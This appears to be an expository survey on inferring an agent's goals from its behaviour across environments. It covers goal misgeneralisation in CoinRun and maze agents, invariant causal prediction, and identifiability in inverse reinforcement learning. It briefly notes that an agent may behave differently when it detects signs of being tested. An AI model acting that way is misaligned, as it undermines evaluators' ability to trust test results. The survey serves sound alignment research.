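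An agent's memory counts as an input to its policy. The CoinRun agent has no memory and acts on the current image alone. An agent with memory might turn back for a coin it had passed and could no longer see, so it could act differently on two identical images. If it passed coins more often in one environment than in another and nobody recorded its memory, the current image would fail the invariance test.

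For a language model, the text so far serves as memory, including any reasoning the model has written. This text is easy to record, but it may not affect the answer in the way a reader would expect. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B often reached the correct number in its reasoning and then chose the wrong option, usually A. A language model used as a judge found this in 66 percent of the test questions. A stricter check, comparing only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found it in 19 percent.

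Any fixed program satisfies the invariance assumption in this way, including a thermostat or a program that always presses "right", so passing the test is no evidence that a policy has a goal. As with the mouse, knowing which inputs drive the behaviour does not reveal a goal either, because a policy that responds to the wall might be seeking it, avoiding it or using it as a landmark.

When a network is frozen, a researcher can often find these inputs more quickly by changing one and running the network again. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin. Invariant causal prediction is more useful when a researcher has records of an agent's behaviour but cannot run the agent.

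### Pixels, exact copies and untested levels

The CoinRun model that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Understanding RL Vision* receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. If each of these is a predictor, the number of possible sets of predictors has 3,700 digits, which is too many to test. Finding the causes would not be much use anyway, because the coin and the obstacles can appear almost anywhere in the image, so nearly every pixel may be a cause.

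A researcher would instead use a few meaningful variables, such as the positions of the coin and the wall. But then the frozen weights don't ensure invariance. If the policy responds to enemies and nobody recorded them, the agent would act differently at the same coin and wall positions in an environment with more enemies.

If the program always takes the most probable action instead of picking at random, the action is an exact function of the inputs. The residuals for the true causes are then all zero, so a test that compares their variances breaks down. Any predictor that is an exact copy of a true cause also passes, however much data there is, as the coin did in the training levels. The researcher can avoid the first problem by using the network's probabilities as the target, but only new environments can distinguish a true cause from its exact copy.

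A frozen policy applies the same rule everywhere, but tests reveal that rule only for the inputs they include. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained with the cheese always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Someone who tested only one of these kinds of maze would have wrongly concluded that the network had a single goal.

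In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. Reflecting or rotating the grids did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. A policy can therefore be invariant to several changes and still respond to another. Tests can also mislead if an agent behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

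Some evidence suggests that behaviour in untested environments is predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They used three quarters of the pairs to estimate how strongly each agent preferred each object. These estimates correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

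Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour. Preferences also depended on the whole training history. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for features of the first. Studying how training affects preferences in this way comes close to treating the goal as the target.

### How many levels must separate the goals

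The 2 percent of levels that made such a difference in CoinRun would not be enough in every game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers reward from levels where it does not. If the best possible score is 1 and only 1 percent of training levels are of the first kind, an agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

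In their experiments, a mouse in a maze learned to go to the usual corner instead of to the cheese unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share, while 1 percent was enough in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. Training worked better when they repeatedly chose levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The agent then kept going for the cheese even when only 1 percent of the original levels had it away from the corner. This method cannot help if there are no separating levels to find and the training program cannot create any.

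Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked GPT-4 what might go wrong with an agent trained to find cheese near one corner of a maze. In 80 percent of queries, the response included the problem that training did not separate the cheese from its location. They used GPT-4's judgements of the agent's behaviour to build a new reward, then continued training in the original mazes. This helped for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, probably because the agent's behaviour in those mazes was the same whichever goal the new reward favoured.

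Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 new levels with moved coins, without giving it any rewards. From these levels, their algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person had to choose the intended one by looking at two images. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

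Testing a frozen policy requires fewer separating levels than training a good one. A researcher can put these levels in their own environment, so it does not matter how rare they were in training.

### Agents and devices

Knowing which inputs drive a policy doesn't settle whether it makes sense to describe the policy as having a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treat this as a choice between two kinds of description. Describing a system as a device means specifying directly how it responds to each input. Describing it as an agent means specifying a goal and predicting that the system will usually take the best action to achieve it.

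They calculate how probable the observed actions are under each kind of description, averaging over many possible devices and many possible goals. If M_d and M_g are these averages, and both kinds of description were equally plausible beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In one example, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. When it takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon, its actions are about 940 times as probable under the goal descriptions as under the device descriptions, so it is almost certainly an agent in this sense. When it moves along the walls, a short rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn", predicts its path better than any of the four goals, so it counts as a device, even though it might seem to want to avoid the walls.

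Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, this comparison can count a frozen policy as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without looking ahead. Fully describing how it responds to each position would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state.

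Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills. They tried it on scripted paths through a grid. A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a probability of over 99.9 percent of coming from an agent, as did a path to the true goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of about 7 percent.

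Orseau and colleagues did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The outcome is hard to guess. "Move right, and jump if something is in the way" is a short rule much like the one for following walls, so the CoinRun agent might count as a device, even though it is the standard example of an agent with the wrong goal. They also accept that their measure is subjective, because the result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers.

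The comparison also needs levels where the two goals predict different actions. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" predict the same actions in every training level, so data from those levels cannot change how probable one goal is relative to the other.

### Invariant prediction in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) also use invariant causal prediction to build better agents. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, they use it to decide which parts of an agent's observations it needs. Their target is the reward, which the engineers can record. The environments share underlying states and rewards but look different, as when the lighting changes in a robot's workplace.

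An agent needs to know more than the direct causes of the reward, because it also has to predict later rewards. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but their velocities affect the rewards that follow. The algorithm therefore runs invariant causal prediction on the reward, then on each cause it finds, and so on until it finds nothing new. It divides α by the number of variables to account for the repeated runs.

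They tested this in a simulation with three variables, the third of which had no effect on the others. The algorithm correctly kept only the first two. When new environments set the third variable to unusual values, predictions based on the first two were unaffected, while the errors of an ordinary regression on all three grew without limit. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and becomes very slow with many variables. For images, they trained a network to extract features that predict what happens next but don't indicate which environment an image came from. This method worked better than the alternatives in their experiments, but it lacks the coverage guarantee.

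If the coin's position varied, an approach like this might identify the coin as a cause of the reward in CoinRun, but the engineers already know that. Removing irrelevant inputs would not necessarily prevent the wrong behaviour, because an agent can keep moving to the right without any information about the wall.

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, take an expert's action as the target, so that a program can learn to imitate the expert in new environments. They assume that the expert's policy depends on features common to all the environments. For example, a driver might respond to the road and other cars in the same way whatever the scenery. They also assume that the program's observations are enough to recover everything that affects the expert's actions. Finally, they require that the environments do not intervene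 on the causes of the action, although invariant causal prediction allows such interventions.

The expert's policy is certain to stay the same if the expert is a frozen network, but this is a substantial assumption to make about a doctor, who may treat the same patient differently in a hospital with fewer beds.

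## Inferring a reward function from behaviour in several worlds

A doctor may treat the same patient differently in a hospital that is short of beds but still have the same goal, such as sending as many people as possible home healthy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that goal from the doctor's policy, representing it as a reward function, which is a numerical score over states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high total. Methods that use several environments usually assume that the reward function is the same in all of them and that the policy adapts to each.

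In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite Lucas's argument about economic policy as the reason to infer the reward and not just copy the agent's policy.

### Why one world is not enough

In a single environment, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons for this from the harmful one. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, is harmless because it changes no decision in any environment. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, but it can be ruled out by assuming that the agent has a goal.

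The harmful reason is that the environment may never force the agent to choose between the things it might want. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest route to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like square y, which is on the way. If the experimenter rearranges the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only four, the agent's choice shows how much it values one relative to the other.

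Without such experiments, a researcher has to choose one of the rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the algorithms in the field as different principles for choosing that reward.

### Which rewards fit a softly optimal agent

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not how strongly. Much of the theory therefore assumes a softly optimal agent, which takes better actions more often but gives every action some chance. Such an agent maximises its expected total of reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. A higher λ, called the temperature, makes its choices more random. Rewards t steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as immediate ones, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

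Let V(s) be the largest total the agent can expect from state s onwards. If it takes action a in s and behaves optimally afterwards, it can expect

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and V(s) turns out to equal λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Together these give

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives the reward:

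r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Suppose an observer knows the policy exactly, along with λ, γ and the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action). Then V is the only unknown on the right of the formula, and Cao and colleagues prove that it can be any function. To check this, choose any V and define r by the formula. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and because the action probabilities sum to 1, λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals V(s). So V is a consistent value function for this reward, and the observed policy is optimal for it.

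With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n of the reward's numbers remain undetermined. Watching the agent for longer in the same world doesn't help, since the observer already knows the policy perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to an earlier econometrics paper by Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

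### Two rooms and three worlds

A small example shows what a second world adds. An agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step it chooses "stay" or "move". Whatever it chooses, it receives a reward of 1 if it starts the step in B and 0 if it starts in A. Let λ = 1 and γ = ½. The worlds differ in how reliably the actions work, and when an action fails, the agent ends up in the room it did not choose.

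The better action is "move" in A and "stay" in B. In each world, the agent takes the better action equally often in both rooms.

| World | "Stay" works | "Move" works | Agent takes the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 56% |

The observer sees these percentages and knows how each world works, but doesn't know the reward. We write D for V(B) − V(A). The observer doesn't know D either, and it may differ between worlds. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the behaviour, so we can set the reward for staying in A to zero. The formula then gives the other three rewards.

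| World | Move in A | Stay in B | Move in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.5D₁ | 0.5 + 0.5D₁ | D₁ |
| 2 | 0.25 − 0.25D₂ | 0.25 + 0.75D₂ | D₂ |
| 3 | 0.25 − 0.3D₃ | 0.25 + 0.9D₃ | 1.2D₃ |

In world 1 alone, every value of D₁ fits the behaviour. D₁ = 1 gives the true reward, which is 0 in room A and 1 in room B. With D₁ = 0, the agent doesn't care which room it is in, but earns 0.5 for choosing "move" in A and 0.5 for choosing "stay" in B. An agent that likes room B therefore behaves the same in world 1 as one that likes the actions that lead there in this world.

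The reward is the same in worlds 1 and 2, so each column must agree across them. The last column gives D₁ = D₂ = D. The column for moving in A then gives 0.5 − 0.5D = 0.25 − 0.25D, so D = 1, and only the true reward fits the behaviour in both worlds. An agent that liked the actions themselves would have kept choosing them 62 percent of the time, even when they worked less often.

Behaviour in worlds 2 and 3 doesn't determine the reward function, although the worlds' dynamics clearly differ. All three columns reduce to D₂ = 1.2D₃, which leaves D₂ free. The agent could like room B, or it could receive a reward of 0.25 for each of the two better actions.

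A second discount factor can replace a second set of dynamics. With γ = 0.8 in world 1, the agent takes the better action 69 percent of the time, and the reward for moving becomes 0.8 − 0.8D in A and D in B. Comparing these rewards with the first row again gives D = 1.

### The general condition

For any two worlds, setting the two formulas for r(s,a) equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the values of V₁ and V₂ in every state, 2|S| numbers in all, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two worlds, and I the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

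[ I − γ₁Tₐ¹   I − γ₂Tₐ² ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The missing 1 is the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. The two-room example needs a rank of 3. Worlds 1 and 2 reach it, while worlds 2 and 3 have a rank of 2.

Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition. They call two worlds value-distinguishing if the equation

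w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and u is constant. If it could hold for other functions, we could add them to V₁ and V₂ and get a different reward that explained both policies equally well.

The condition seems easy to meet in artificial worlds. Rolland and colleagues found that it held in all 100 of their random examples with 18 states and five actions, and on a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves were random 40 percent of the time in one world and 20 percent in the other. But Cao and colleagues point out that two worlds can meet the condition and still be so similar that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. Near-violations of faithfulness cause a similar problem.

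One world can be enough if the actions have sufficiently varied effects and the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. In world 1, the reward for moving in A would then equal the reward for staying there, which gives D₁ = 1. But assuming that the reward depends only on the state already answers whether the agent likes the room or the action.

For some goals, no number of worlds is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any case where part of the state evolves independently of the agent, like the weather. An agent may much prefer sunny days, but its choices can't reveal this if they don't affect the sunshine. In an experiment on a grid where a changing wind pushed the agent around, even many worlds with different winds never identified the reward. After four of them, though, any reward that fitted the agent's behaviour also gave the right policy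 for other wind patterns. In general, the rewards that fit two worlds give the right policy in a third if watching the agent there would not narrow them down further.

Restricting the form of the reward also helps identify it. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, and the matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, behaviour in two worlds was enough to determine the three weights exactly.

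### Choosing the worlds

An experimenter who can design the worlds needs very few. Amin and Singh consider an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on its state. They prove that the number of worlds needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in the inferred rewards, once these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

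The method first finds the best state. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises α for the next experiment if the agent gambles and lowers α if it stays. The α at which the agent switches from gambling to staying gives the value of that state. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, the method takes about 30 experiments.

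Few experimenters can make any state lead to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. In this maze, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best single-maze method they tested misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They prove that repeatedly choosing the maze expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

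*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a program that learns from a person but doesn't always choose the tasks. The person has constant concerns, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. If the same task keeps recurring, the program may never identify the constant concerns. But it can make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) serious mistakes, where d is the number of reward parameters and ε is the loss above which a mistake counts as serious. The number is limited because each such mistake prompts a demonstration that rules out many of the remaining candidate rewards.

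The choice of worlds also matters for softly optimal agents. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a program choose among 100 random mazes, each time picking the one expected to reveal most about the reward. It did as well after 20 demonstrations as a program that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked off every goal. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally.

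### How the assumptions differ from those of invariant causal prediction

Both methods compare environments and look for something that stays the same, but they put the constant part in different places.

| | Invariant causal prediction | Inverse reinforcement learning in several worlds |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | distribution of the target given its parents | reward function |
| What may change | the predictors' mechanisms | dynamics, discount factor and policy |
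| What the researcher must know | which environment each observation comes from | dynamics, discount factors, temperature and the agent's beliefs |
| How the agent chooses | no assumption | softly optimally, or by another known rule |
| If the environments differ too little | fewer causes reported | a family of rewards remains |
| Result | a set of direct causes | a reward up to a constant |

Suppose someone applied invariant causal prediction to the two rooms, with the action as the target and the room as the predictor. The set {room} would fail the invariance test in worlds 1 and 2, because the agent takes the better action 62 percent of the time in one world and 56 percent in the other. It would pass in worlds 2 and 3. The reward can therefore be identified from the pair of worlds where invariance fails, but not from the pair where it holds.

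If a frozen policy acts the same way in a given state in every world, as the CoinRun agent's does, it can always be explained by a reward for the actions themselves. Setting V to zero in every world gives this reward, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). If the worlds satisfy the rank condition, the method can return only this reward, whatever the engineers rewarded. Inverse reinforcement learning across worlds therefore needs an agent that adapts to each world, through further training or because it can observe which world it is in.

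Like the mouse, the agent also has to know about the change. Suppose an agent that likes room B enters world 2 without noticing that its actions have become less reliable. It keeps taking the better action 62 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes it knows the dynamics will wrongly conclude that it likes the actions. The E in the formula is the agent's expectation, so the observer can use the true dynamics only if the agent's beliefs about them are correct.

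The assumption about how the agent chooses is a little more flexible. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if another penalty of a suitable mathematical form replaces entropy, provided the observer knows which one. An observer who doesn't know the temperature λ can recover only r/λ, so both the scale of the reward and the constant remain unknown.

The identification results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly, so they contain no error rate like the α of invariant causal prediction. Villin and colleagues supply one for finite data. They construct a region around the estimated reward that contains the true one, as far as the available worlds can reveal it, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ. Unlike the guarantee of invariant causal prediction, this one holds only once the demonstrations carry enough information about every part of the reward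 that these worlds can reveal. It also requires a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In a new world where other parts of the reward matter, an error may remain however many demonstrations the researcher collects.

### Rewards that several demonstrators share

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the invariance principle directly to the reward. The target is a label for whether an expert would take a given step, the predictors are features of the step, and each expert is an environment. The method looks for features whose relation to the label is the same for every expert. Its algorithm adds a penalty when one expert's demonstrations fit a different reward better than the shared one. It doesn't test sets of predictors, so it has no coverage guarantee.

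In one experiment, three groups of experts crossed a grid to the same corner by different paths, with far more demonstrations of one path than of the others. Ordinary methods pooled the demonstrations and learned a reward that overfitted them. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected the different paths. In another experiment, with simulated walking robots, the researchers learned a reward, changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy on that reward. Across a range of changes in mass, the penalty improved the results for three of the five robots and did not worsen them for the other two. The robots' demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to some of the actions, so this experiment mainly tested how well the method copes with careless demonstrators.

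Real experts may want different things. The paper treats such differences as interventions on the experts' behaviour, but different goals also change which steps each expert would take, and therefore the mechanism that produces the target. Strictly, this breaks the first assumption of invariant causal prediction. The method can then at best find what the experts' goals have in common.

### Agents that choose badly

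All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that takes a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

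Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

We can also take the true pair and reverse both the reward function and the way the agent chooses. An agent that likes room B and chooses sensibly behaves in every world just like one that hates room B and systematically chooses what is worst for it, so further experiments cannot tell them apart.

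Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. The reversed pair is about as long as the true one. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of the effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about the absurd and reversed pairs are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they do not prove it.

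Armstrong and Mindermann allow that the task may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. So they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. With a few of these built in, data might supply the rest. One attempt they cite starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

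Small departures from rationality seem manageable. Villin and colleagues find that their results still hold if the expert is not quite the kind of agent they assume, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal it is. Ruling out the agent that hates room B requires only the assumption that agents usually do better than chance by their own standards. It is harder to tell a weak preference from a noisy planner. An agent that takes the better action 56 percent of the time in world 1 could like room B half as much as the original agent does, or like it just as much but have twice the temperature. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how an agent works inside could help to narrow down its planner.

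### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

In the two rooms, the observer knew the agent's beliefs and worked out its reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider the reverse case, in which the observer can record how well each outcome scores by the agent's own goal but cannot see the agent's model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises its expected score and that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

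In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and recovery also depends on whether a patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Without intervention, 40 percent of patients are at level 1. All of these would recover with treatment 1, and half of them with treatment 0. Suppose that another drug puts every patient at level 1. Among those who would have been at level 1 anyway, treatment 1 cures an extra 20 percent of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would do at level 1, and the system's model could imply that treatment 1 is better for every one of them, or worse for every one. Treatment 1's overall advantage in recovery rate, according to that model, could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer who knows the system's goal exactly still can't tell which treatment it would choose.

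Watching the agent in more environments can narrow this range, just as it narrows the family of rewards. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded.

The range widens if the system pursues a proxy for the recorded score. If at least 90 percent of patients who count as healthy by the recorded measure also count as healthy by the system's own standard, the guaranteed range for treatment 1's advantage grows to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no known link between the two standards, the range runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible value and so gives no information.

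### Language models

Researchers have begun to use inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards implicit in language models trained on human feedback. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that these methods still face an old problem, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. It treats failures specially when fitting the reward, and reports that this makes the reconstructed rewards sharper and more stable.

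It is hard to add a second world for a model that only writes text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the next state is that text with the piece added. A new prompt changes where the model starts but not these dynamics, so it adds no equations of the kind that separated worlds 1 and 2. A model that operates software or a robot can face different dynamics.

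Language models can also infer reward functions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write candidate reward functions as code, and keeps improving the candidates that best explain an expert's demonstrations. The recovered rewards were good enough to train strong policies for simulated robots, instruction-following games and tasks on Android phones. A person can read the code and see, for example, whether it rewards being in a room or taking the action that leads there. If both versions fit the demonstrations, the reader still needs to see how the agent behaves in another world, or know something else about the agent, to decide between them.
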